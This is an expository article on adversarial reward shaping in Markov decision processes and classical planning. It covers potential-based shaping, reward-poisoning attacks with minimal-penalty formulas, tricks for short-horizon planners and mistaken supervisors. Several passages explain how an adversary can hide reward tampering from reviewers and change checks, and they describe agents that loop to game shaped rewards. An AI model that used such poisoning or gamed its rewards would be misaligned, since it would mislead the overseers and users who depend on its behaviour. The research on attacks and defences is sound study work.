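# Adversarial reward shaping in Markov decision processes and automated planning under incomplete information

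## Markov decision processes, planning and reward shaping

In adversarial reward shaping, one party changes an agent's reward to make the agent behave in a particular way when it cannot simply order the agent to do so. The agent still maximizes reward, but different behaviour now earns the most. The party that changes the reward is called the adversary, whether or not its aims are harmful. For example, a company that plants fake servers to mislead an intruder is the intruder's adversary. In most realistic cases, the adversary has incomplete information. It may not know how the environment responds to actions or what the agent values.

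### The model and a small example

Most of the theory is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

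Suppose a warehouse cart starts at a loading dock with a crate to deliver. From the dock, it can go down a ramp to a nearby shelf, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the task, or take a corridor to a hall, which gives no reward. From the hall, it can go on to the main store, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, or return to the dock for no reward. Every move always succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

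A policy π is a rule that picks an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards that an agent collects if it starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and then follows π. For the cart, going onward from the hall is worth 10. At the dock, the corridor is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 6 for the ramp, so the optimal policy takes the corridor and goes onward. Turning back from the hall and then acting optimally from the dock is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

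A policy's occupancy measure gives, for each state and action, the probability that the agent takes that action in that state at step t, discounted by γ^t and summed over all steps. Under the optimal policy the cart takes the corridor at step 0 and goes onward at step 1, so the measure is 1 for the corridor, 0.9 for the onward move, and 0 for the other two actions. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the policy's value. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the measure because payoff is a complicated function of the policy but a linear function of the occupancy measure, and linear functions are much easier to optimize. (Chi and colleagues multiply every entry by 1 − γ to get a probability distribution, which does not change any comparison.) Adding an extra reward x to some state and action raises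 a policy's value by exactly x times the policy's occupancy there, so it has no effect on a policy that never takes that action in that state.

### Agents that plan and agents that learn

An exact planner has the transition probabilities and the reward function in hand and computes its policy from them. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

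where E is the average over next states s′. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side over and over; each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. For the cart, starting from zero, one sweep gives 6 for the ramp and 0 for the corridor. The next sweep corrects the corridor to 9. One more settles turning back at 8.1, and after that nothing moves. A planner that stopped after a single sweep would send the cart down the ramp, which is limited lookahead in its simplest form. To influence an exact planner, an adversary needs to alter the reward function once, before the planning starts.

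A learning agent lacks the model and must learn from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of each action value. After every step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just visited a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. It does not estimate the transition probabilities. Other learners estimate them by counting how often each action led to each state, then plan in the resulting MDP as if it were the real one. Such an agent is both a learner and a planner, since it plans with a model (its world model) built from data. An adversary can alter a learner's rewards one at a time as they arrive, but it usually has to do so for many steps before the policy changes.

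Classical planning omits both chance and discounting. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) describes the task as finding the sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal at the least total cost. The standard notation, STRIPS, describes a state by a list of facts, such as "cargo 1 is at Los Angeles airport". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, loading cargo 1 into a plane requires both to be at the same airport, and afterwards the cargo is in the plane. A STRIPS problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of fully specified actions, with one Load action for each combination of cargo, plane and airport.

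A few lines of STRIPS can describe a vast number of states. A Rubik's cube, for example, has more than 43 quintillion, too many for any planner to enumerate. Classical planners such as the widely used Fast Downward instead search with a heuristic, which estimates the remaining distance to the goal. Because a classical planner has no reward signal to intercept, an adversary changes the planning problem itself. In the attacks by Vie and colleagues, the adversary removes actions.

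### Which changes to the reward are harmless

Reward shaping was first used to help the learner, and its name comes from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the dog to complete the whole task may never give a reward, so the trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and finally for picking them up. The equivalent in an MDP is to add a shaping term F to the reward for each transition.

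A careless shaping term changes the task. Suppose a designer tries to nudge the cart towards the main store by adding a reward of 3 every time it moves from the dock to the hall. Delivery to the main store is now worth 3 + 9 = 12. But a cart that shuttles between dock and hall forever collects 3 on every other step, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so an exact planner shuttles and never delivers. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered a similar problem in 1998, as described in Toryn Klassen's 2016 slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

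Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which shaping terms are safe. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and let

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Then every policy that is optimal with the shaping term is optimal without it, and the other way round. The proof takes only a few lines. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping terms add up to

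[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the opening bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the next one, and so on down the line, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. After N steps only γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γ^N Φ(s_N) vanishes as N grows. Averaging over all the paths that a policy π may produce from s gives

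V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

where V′ is the value with shaping. The shift Φ(s) is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies from s cannot change. Action values shift in the same way, by −Φ(s) for every action in state s. The gaps between actions therefore survive exactly, and a policy that was nearly optimal stays nearly optimal. (Klassen's slides reach the result by another route: subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, rearrange, and the outcome is the Bellman equation of the shaped process.)

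For the cart, a potential of 3 for the hall and 0 everywhere else adds 2.7 to the reward for the corridor move and subtracts 3 from the reward for any move out of the hall. A round trip now earns 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.

| Action values for the cart | Ramp | Corridor | Onward | Turn back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Bonus of 3 for entering the hall | 6 | 15.8 | 10 | 14.2 |
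| Potential of 3 for the hall | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5.1 |

The plain bonus makes turning back better than going onward. With the potential, both values in the hall drop by 3, so their order doesn't change.

The theorem can fail when a task ends. If the process stops after N steps, the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not vanish, and it depends on the agent's choices, which determine where and when the process stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping they are worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward for any γ above 10/99. The problem can arise even when the endings have equal potentials. If both of the cart's end points have a potential of 40, the ramp is worth 6 + 36 = 42 and the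 corridor route 9 + 32.4 = 41.4, only because the ramp ends a step sooner. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a trajectory stops. A time limit raises the same problem in a milder form. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) treats a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps, where the leftover is at most γ^324 times the largest potential. With γ at 0.99, that would be about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

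Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, no other kind of change is safe in general, because for any shaping term without the potential form, there is some MDP in which it makes a suboptimal policy look optimal. The same term may be harmless in a particular MDP. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for entering the hall also lacks the potential form, but shuttling then earns only about 2.6 and the cart still delivers to the main store. Potential-based changes are therefore useless to an adversary facing an exact planner, and whether any other change is large enough to work depends on details of the MDP that the adversary may not know.

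The effect of shaping on learners is less clear-cut, because the theorem covers only the optimal policy, not how long an agent takes to find it. A good potential speeds convergence. If Φ equals the optimal value function, every optimal value in the shaped process is zero, so value iteration started from zero converges immediately. A bad potential, as Parr notes, slows convergence and wastes exploration but doesn't change the optimal policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example with lava on the map and a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal. Halfway to the goal, the best possible step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because death ends the episode and resets the potential to zero. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds. An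 exact planner accounts for that total, but a learner early in training relies mostly on the rewards for individual steps.

The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the guidance adapts during training, and the guarantee does not automatically hold for these methods.

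### The adversary and what it may not know

The phrase "adversarial reward shaping" goes back at least to Zhu (2018). *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* defines it on a multi-armed bandit, in effect an MDP with a single state. At each step the agent pulls one of k arms and receives a random reward. The adversary intercepts the reward r, adds a number u, and passes on r + u. It wants the agent to keep pulling a target arm. Its penalty at each step is u², plus λ if the agent pulls a different arm. The target need not be the worst arm, so the adversary may be indifferent to how well the agent does.

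In an MDP, the adversary targets a policy instead of an arm. Suppose the target policy is to take the ramp. Adding 4 to the ramp's reward raises its value from 6 to 10, above the corridor's 9, so the agent's best response, meaning its optimal policy under the poisoned reward, is to take the ramp. The attack succeeds by a margin of 1, so the adversary can tolerate an error of up to 1. Finding the smallest such change in a large MDP takes some computation, but the arithmetic is similar.

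That calculation used the whole description of the cart, and Zhu's adversary likewise observes the bandit completely. Real adversaries often lack some of this information, such as the transitions. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a seller on an online marketplace who posts fake purchases and reviews to push a product up the rankings. The fake purchases and reviews affect the ranking system's reward, but the seller has little idea how the market will react to a different ranking. Similarly, an adversary that does not know where the cart's corridor leads cannot tell whether 4 is enough.

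The true rewards may also be hidden from the attacker. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, consider a drone whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS. An attacker who fakes the GPS signal falsifies the reward, but cannot work out the true reward without knowing the destination. Huang and Zhu use costs instead of rewards and classify attackers by their information. An "omniscient" attacker knows the transition probabilities and the true cost of every action in every state. A "peer" sees the same states, actions and costs as the agent. An "ignorant" attacker sees only past costs, and a "blind" one sees nothing.

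When the agent is a person or a firm, the missing information is often its private reward, which reflects its own preferences and cannot be observed directly. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the examples of a firm that offers discounts to a consumer and parents who offer television time to a child who would rather go to the park than come home. The outside party can observe the agent's actions and add incentives, and the agent then plans to maximize the sum of its own reward and the incentive. How large the incentive must be depends on the agent's private reward. Zhang and Parkes argue that asking the agent about its preferences is not much of a solution, since a party that cannot dictate the agent's actions can hardly force it to answer questions.

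An adversary may also not know the agent's algorithm, as when the marketplace seller does not know which ranking method the platform runs. Rakhsha and colleagues assume only that the learner is efficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it makes mistakes goes to zero over time. Every no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero over time, meets that condition. For classical planners, Vie and colleagues distinguish adversaries that know the planner's search heuristic from black-box adversaries that do not. Someone who blocks roads to delay a self-driving vehicle could be either kind.

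Even an adversary that knows the MDP, the rewards and the algorithm can be wrong about how the agent responds. *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies a defender who places decoys in a computer network to lure an intruder to one of them. The intruder plans a route through the network as an MDP and cannot tell decoys from real targets. Ma and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the intruder is after and that the intruder, when indifferent between routes, takes the one the defender prefers. Wu and colleagues drop the assumption about ties. They also allow for a defender who is unsure how the intruder perceives the altered rewards, and for an intruder who does not always choose the best route.

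Even small doubts of this kind can affect which route the cart takes. If the adversary adds exactly 3 to the ramp, the ramp and the corridor are both worth 9, and the choice depends on how the cart breaks ties. If the adversary adds 4 but the cart registers only 70 per cent of the change, the ramp is worth 8.8 and the cart still takes the corridor.

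## How a changed reward leads to unforeseen behaviour

A reward change can cause unintended behaviour even when the agent registers all of it and has no ties to break. The cart shuttled between dock and hall because its designer offered far too large a bonus. A modest bonus that looks well chosen can have the same effect, and an adversary can make this mistake as easily as a designer.

### Loops

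Suppose an agent in state A can either finish, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, or move to state B, which gives no reward. From B it can only return to A. The discount factor is 0.9, so the agent finishes at once. An adversary wants it to make one detour through B first, perhaps because a camera there will photograph it, and adds a reward of 0.5 for moving from B back to A. The adversary chooses this amount because one detour followed by finishing then has a discounted value of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.07, slightly more than the 2 for finishing at once.

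The agent makes the detour and then never finishes. Back in A it has the same options with the same values as before, so it makes the same choice. Looping forever is worth

0.45 + 0.81 × 0.45 + 0.81² × 0.45 + … = 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.37

which beats finishing after any number of laps. Measured by the original reward, the agent now earns nothing.

No other bonus would have produced a single detour either. A bonus b makes one detour better than none if 0.9b + 1.62 is above 2, so b must be above about 0.42. Looping forever becomes better than finishing at exactly the same threshold, so behaviour jumps from no detours to endless ones. This happens because an optimal policy needs only the current state, which does not record whether the agent has already been to B. To get a single detour, the adversary would have to give the bonus only on the first visit and make "has visited B" part of the state.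 A smaller bonus is enough to make a more patient agent loop forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.04.

Potential-based shaping cannot make an exact planner loop forever instead of finishing. If A has a potential of zero, a lap adds nothing, as with the cart's round trip. Other potentials give a lap a positive reward. With Φ(A) = −10 and Φ(B) = 0, a lap earns 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9, and looping forever earns 10 in total. But if the end state has a potential of zero, the agent gets the same 10 at once by finishing, plus the 2, so it still finishes.

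Grześ uses the occupancy measure to show why the potential form prevents such loops. Under any policy, the discounted frequency with which the agent leaves a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted frequency of moves into it. Shaping adds γΦ(s) for each arrival in s and subtracts Φ(s) for each departure. When Grześ sums these terms over all states, only the negative of the average starting potential remains, and it is the same for every policy.

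The cancellation depends on the factor γ. Suppose a designer forgets γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of 4 for B. The agent gains 4 on entering B and loses 4 one step later, but discounting reduces that loss to 3.6. Each lap therefore nets 0.4, and looping forever is worth about 2.1, so the agent never finishes.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked the theorem numerically on a three-state chain. They tried four potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times the reward, and the optimal policy was the same each time. The check offers limited reassurance because the end state kept its potential. A constant potential of 1 lowered the optimal value from 0.9 to 0.71, but the value would have fallen to −0.1 if the end state's potential had been zero. If that potential had been below about −1.7, the agent would have done better never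 to finish, so an adversary who can set it can change the agent's behaviour without a loop of bonuses.

### Planners that look only a few steps ahead

The invariance theorem assumes that the planner counts rewards to the end of the task, but many planners lack the computation to do so. If a planner stops searching after h steps, the shaping terms add up to γ^h Φ(s_h) − Φ(s₀), as in a task that ends early, so the potential acts as an estimate of each final state's value. Chess programs have long relied on such estimates. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) call them leaf-evaluation heuristics in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, because the states where the search stops are the leaves of the search tree.

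If the same two states have no bonus and B has a potential of 3, a one-step planner in A compares 2 for finishing with 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for stepping to B. It steps to B, has to return to A, searches one step ahead again and steps back to B, so it never finishes. The shaping is potential-based, and an exact planner would finish at once.

A two-step planner is not misled, because going to B and back ends in A, where the potential is zero, but a three-step planner is misled again. An adversary who does not know the search depth can solve this problem by giving A a potential of 3 as well, so that every unfinished plan ends in a state with potential 3. The table shows the value that the planner in A computes for its best plan of each kind, omitting the −Φ(A) term that all plans share.

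| Steps searched | Finish at once | Step to B, potential of 3 at B only | Step to B, potential of 3 at A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.62 | 1.97 |

A potential of 3 is too small against a planner that searches four or more steps, but a larger one works. Against a planner that searches 20 steps, the adversary needs a potential of about 16.5 in both states, which also works against every planner with a shorter search. The adversary therefore needs to know nothing about the search except an upper limit on its depth. A reviewer who checked only that the shaping term had the potential-based form would approve it.

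Sorg and colleagues prove that every leaf-evaluation heuristic has a potential that ranks the planner's options identically, and that every potential has a matching heuristic. A well-chosen potential can help the planner. If the potential equals the optimal value function and the planner computes its averages exactly, even a one-step search picks the best action.

They also prove that unrestricted reward changes can do more than potentials. If two paths share a start and an end but pass through different states in the middle, any potential adds the same amount to both, while a general reward change can favour one of them. The difference matters for planners that estimate values from samples, because sampling errors arise throughout the search tree and a potential corrects only its ends. Sorg and colleagues tested this on 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits, using two planners. One drew two random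 outcomes for each action, and the other, the tree-search method UCT, drew 100 trajectories for each decision. In both cases an online procedure adjusted the rewards to improve the planner's performance. General rewards brought behaviour close to the optimum at every search depth tested. Potentials did worse, and deeper search made them less effective. Sorg and colleagues were trying to help the planner, but an adversary facing a sampling planner would probably also get more control from general rewards than from potentials.

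Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, used reward shaping to steer a planner that could not fully observe the state and had to plan from its beliefs. In their test problem, the agent earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving the grid. With a short search, the planner leaves as soon as it can to collect the certain 10. A potential that favoured being sure about every rock before leaving kept the planner in the grid, where it earned far more of the original reward. By the same mechanism, a hostile potential could keep the planner there for no benefit.

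### Bonuses that come from a plan

Good potentials are hard to write by hand, so researchers have looked for ways to generate them. *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2008) derives them from a STRIPS plan. The agent moves through a maze of rooms with six flags. It earns a reward only at the exit, in proportion to the flags it has collected, and reaching the exit ends the episode. A classical planner takes a rough map, which lists the doors between rooms and the room that holds each flag, and returns a 16-step plan. A state's potential is the number of the plan step it corresponds to. If the agent strays from the plan, it keeps the potential of the last plan state it visited, so the shaping does not penalise it for straying.

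With a correct plan, the method helped a lot. Without shaping, SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that builds no model, never learned to collect more than one flag in ten runs. With the plan, it collected all six in some runs. DynaQ, which also learns a model and practises on it between real moves, improved from an average of 5.4 flags to all six in every run. Grześ and Kudenko then gave both learners flawed plans.

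| Flaw in the plan | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a door, so the route is too long | Little harm | Little harm |
| Relies on a door that does not exist | Learning breaks down | Close to the optimum |
| Leaves out a flag | No better than the flawed plan | Better than the flawed plan |
| Collects the flags in a wasteful order | No better than the flawed plan | Better only with an extra bonus for each flag |

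The overlooked door did little harm because the shortcut, once the agent found it, raised the potential from 6 to 9 in one move. With the non-existent door, the next increase in potential lay behind a wall. Unlike SARSA, DynaQ could use its learned model to find another route. The maze is small and every move succeeds, which makes an accurate model unusually easy to learn, so DynaQ's advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

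Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) used the same maze in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* to test plans that listed nonexistent flags. They set the potential of end states to zero, as the theorem requires, so the false flags did not change the optimal policy. SARSA still performed worse than it did with a correct plan throughout all 50,000 episodes. Potential-based shaping may therefore be enough for an adversary who only needs to delay a learner.

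Efthymiadis and colleagues also built a way for the agent to repair its plan. The agent tracks how often it finds each flag in the plan. If the ratio of successes to failures falls below 0.3, it searches the room square by square, and if the flag is not there, it deletes the flag and computes a new plan. Within a few hundred episodes, the agent did as well as one that had a correct plan from the start. But the method checks only the flags in the plan, so it can detect a flag that an adversary has invented but not the deletion of a real one, and SARSA could not overcome a missing flag in the earlier experiments. The search also relies on jumping back to earlier states, which is possible only in simulation.

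Newer methods draw potentials from many other sources. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists logical formulas, human demonstrations, large language models and automata that encode a sequence of goals. Anyone who can tamper with one of these sources can alter the shaping without access to the reward itself.

### When the user is wrong about the agent

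A person who writes a reward function relies on beliefs about what the agent can do and what its actions lead to. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) use the gap between those beliefs and the facts to define a misspecified reward. They represent the user's expectations as limits on occupancy. A state the agent must avoid needs an occupancy of zero, and a state it must visit needs an occupancy above zero. A reward function is "human-sufficient" if, in the user's own model of the task, every policy the user thinks the agent might choose meets all the expectations. Such a reward is misspecified if, in the agent's actual model, at least one optimal policy violates an expectation.

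Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with three states. A robot can press one of two switches. The right switch leads to a safe end state and the left to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but believes that the left switch leads to it. Any reward that looks correct to the supervisor therefore makes the robot press left and reach the unsafe state, while any reward that makes it press right looks like a mistake. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function for a method to recover. This counts against approaches such as inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one.

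The unforeseen behaviour in this example arises only because the reward depends on which switch the robot presses. If the supervisor could reward the robot for reaching the safe state, the same reward function would be correct in both models. Rewarding outcomes instead of actions therefore offers partial protection when the agent can recognize the outcome.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's own remedy is to recover the expectations behind the reward. Their algorithm takes the user's model as known and assumes that the user wants the robot to reach some states and avoid others:

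1. In the user's model, find every state that no optimal policy visits. Any state the user wants to avoid must be among these. Then find every state that all optimal policies visit, which must include the user's goals.
2. In the robot's actual model, use a linear program over occupancies to look for a policy that avoids the first set and reaches the second, with a penalty for each exception.
3. If the policy needs no exceptions, follow it. Otherwise, ask the user whether the states in conflict really matter, update the sets and solve again.

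In the switch example, the robot infers that the supervisor wants the safe state and presses right without asking, even though the stated reward favours left.

On five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells, the algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. Another method that asks questions failed to solve any problem within half an hour. The conditions were favourable for the algorithm because it had an exact copy of the user's model and the simulated user answered every question correctly.

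The same mismatch arises in classical planning, which has no reward function. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a user who asks a robot for tea. The quickest plan uses poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. The user wants good leaves but has not thought to say so, and suggests a plan that involves climbing a ladder, which the robot cannot do. The robot simulates the suggested plan in the user's model to find the facts that would be true at the end, which must include the real goal. If it can achieve all of these facts together, it does not need to ask the user anything. Otherwise, it asks about individual facts, starting with those likely to be most informative. The robot needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems, but in the block-stacking problems it had to ask about nearly every fact.

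### What an adversary gains from a mistaken user

If an adversary swaps the labels on the two switches, the supervisor writes a harmful reward function and believes it is right. Because the adversary never changes the reward itself, an attack measure based on the size of the reward changes is zero, and a check that the reward reached the robot unaltered would find nothing wrong. The harm is also hard to undo, because a colleague who proposes a reward that works will seem to be sending the robot to the unsafe state.

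The adversary does not need to know which reward the supervisor will choose, since every reward that looks right has the same result. This is because there are only two options. In a larger MDP, two reward functions that both satisfy the supervisor may lead to quite different behaviour in the real environment, and an adversary who cannot tell which one the supervisor will write cannot predict what the agent will do.

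The query algorithm would correct for the swapped labels if the robot had an accurate model of the supervisor's mistake. But if the robot's designers do not know about the swap and assume that the supervisor understands the switches, the robot infers from the reward for pressing left that the supervisor wants the unsafe state and wants to avoid the safe one. The algorithm asks questions only when it finds a conflict, and it finds none here because pressing left satisfies both supposed wishes. Asking the supervisor which end state to reach would reveal the error.

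## What an adversary with full information can do

An adversary who knows every transition probability and every reward can calculate the effect of a reward change before making it. An adversary who knows less needs at least as large a change to induce the same policy, and cannot induce any policy that the fully informed adversary cannot.

### The smallest penalty that works

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversary that can change the reward for any action in any state. The adversary looks for the smallest change that makes the target policy outperform every other deterministic policy by at least a margin ε. In one version of the problem, it can change rewards only for the actions that the target policy does not take in each state, and the solution is a simple formula.

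A policy's score ρ is its expected discounted reward from the start, multiplied by 1 − γ, so an agent that earns 1 on every step scores exactly 1. The formula needs μ(s), the policy's occupancy of state s, to be scaled in the same way. The earlier 2020 paper dealt with average reward per step. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to discounted rewards with this scaling, and the formula is the same in both cases.

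Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an adversary who wants the target policy to beat every other policy by a margin of ε needs to check only its neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in a single state. An MDP with 100 states and two actions per state has about 10^30 policies, but the target has only 100 neighbours. If the target policy beats all its neighbours, no single switch improves it, so it is optimal. For any rival that differs from it in several states, switching at least one of those states back to the target action then raises the rival's score. Repeating this eventually turns the rival into a neighbour that scores at least as high as the original rival. Since the target beats that neighbour by at least ε, it also beats the original rival by at least ε.

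The proof assumes that every policy has some chance of visiting every state. The warehouse cart shows why this is needed. Suppose the target policy, worth 6, is to take the ramp at the dock and turn back in the hall. One neighbour takes the corridor and turns back, which is worth 0. The other takes the ramp and goes onward in the hall, which is also worth 6 because a cart that takes the ramp never reaches the hall. Neither neighbour does better than the target policy, but taking the corridor and going onward is worth 9.

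The size of the penalty comes from comparing the target policy with one neighbour. Let V(s) and Q(s, a) be the target policy's values under the original reward. A neighbour that takes action a in state s gives up V(s) − Q(s, a) each time it does so, and its occupancy of s measures how often that happens. Hence

ρ(target) − ρ(neighbour) = μ(s) × [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

where μ(s) is the neighbour's occupancy. For this difference to be at least ε, V(s) − Q(s, a) must be at least ε/μ(s). Subtracting a penalty from the reward for a in s lowers Q(s, a) by exactly that amount. It leaves V(s) unchanged, because the target policy never takes a in s. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore

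penalty(s, a) = max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ(s)).

Each penalty affects only its own condition, so the adversary can set them one at a time. The resulting change is the smallest possible, whether measured by the largest single change or by the total. The ε/μ(s) term makes penalties larger in rarely visited states, because a mistake there hardly affects the score and a large penalty is needed to make a difference of ε. The formula is specific enough that a defender who recognizes it can partly undo its effect, as some defences do.

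### An example with two routes

Suppose an agent can take a short route, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or a long route, which gives 0 on the first leg and 2 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long route is worth 1.8, so an exact planner takes it. The adversary wants the agent to take the short route, with a margin ε of 0.01.

An agent on the long route is in the start state only at step 0, so its scaled occupancy there is 0.1. The required gap between the routes is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1, and the penalty on the first leg is 1.8 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.9. The long route is then worth 0.9, and the short route is still worth 1. Multiplying both values by 0.1 gives scores of 0.09 and 0.1, which differ by exactly ε.

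The formula does not change the second leg because it is the only action in its state and so counts as a target action. An adversary that can also change target actions has other ways to create the same gap.

| Change | Largest single change | Total change | Change on each run once the agent takes the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the first leg by 0.9 (the formula) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lower the second leg by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
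| Lower both legs by 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Raise the short route by 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lower both legs and raise the short route by 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The best option depends on what might reveal the adversary. Spreading the change over all three rewards reduces the largest single change to about a third of the size. Lowering the second leg's reward by 1 is the largest change in the table, but it may be the least conspicuous because every reward stays within the original range of 0 to 2, whereas the formula produces a reward of −0.9 in a task that had no negative rewards.

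Lowering only the second leg also works for an adversary who cannot access the start state. Huang and Zhu give general conditions under which an adversary can induce any policy by falsifying costs in only some states.

### Attacks on planners and learners

In the offline experiments by Rakhsha and colleagues, the adversary poisons the environment before the victim plans in it. The main test environment is a chain of four states, in which the agent can go left or right. Two states have a reward of 0.5, one has a reward of −0.5, and the experimenters varied the reward of the fourth from −5 to 5. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise puts the agent in a random state. The target policy is to go right in every state.

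Changing the rewards worked at every margin from 0 to 1, because the penalty formula always gives a finite answer, but larger margins required larger changes. Changing only the transition probabilities could not work for margins above 0.85 with average rewards, or above 0.75 with discounted rewards (γ = 0.99). This attack depends on differences between the existing rewards. If every action gave the same reward, no change to the transitions would make one policy better than another.

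Attacks that could also alter the target actions often needed a much smaller maximum change than the formula gives, as in the table above. In the discounted experiments, Rakhsha and colleagues found that changing rewards and transitions together could make the required changes smaller still. The results on a navigation task with nine states were similar.

The computation is quick at this scale. Finding the best reward change took 0.01 seconds for a chain of four states and 0.61 seconds for a chain of 100. Finding the best joint change to rewards and transitions took longer, 8 seconds for four states and 273 seconds for 100, because that problem is not convex and the solver has to approximate it. Rakhsha and colleagues leave large and continuous environments to future work.

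An attack may succeed with smaller reward changes than the formula gives, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove a lower limit for average rewards. Some reward must change by at least α/2 times the largest penalty in the formula, where α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two actions, in the same state or in different ones. In the four-state chain, α is 0.1, so the bound does not rule out an attack whose largest change is a twentieth of the formula's. If two actions never lead to the same state, α is zero and the bound rules out no attack.

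There is more reason to leave the rewards for target actions unchanged when the victim is a learner, because the adversary has to keep falsifying rewards. A bonus on a target action means falsifying the reward every time the learner takes that action, while a penalty on a rival action means doing so only when the learner takes the rival action. Under the penalty formula, a no-regret learner takes rival actions on a share of steps that shrinks to zero, so the average change to the reward per step also goes to zero.

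Rakhsha and colleagues tested this with a margin of 0.1 on UCRL, a learner that plans in the most favourable model its data allow. The average attack cost kept falling when the adversary only penalised rival actions, but the total cost grew in proportion to time when its changes were unrestricted. The discounted tests used a Q-learner that took a random action on 0.1 per cent of steps. Because it never stopped exploring, the cost per step levelled off above zero. The adversary did not use any knowledge of either algorithm, so "full information" here covers the environment and the reward but not how the agent learns.

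### When each change has a limit

Because the penalty formula always has a solution, a fully informed adversary can fail only if something limits its changes. The simplest limit is a cap Δ on the change to any one reward.

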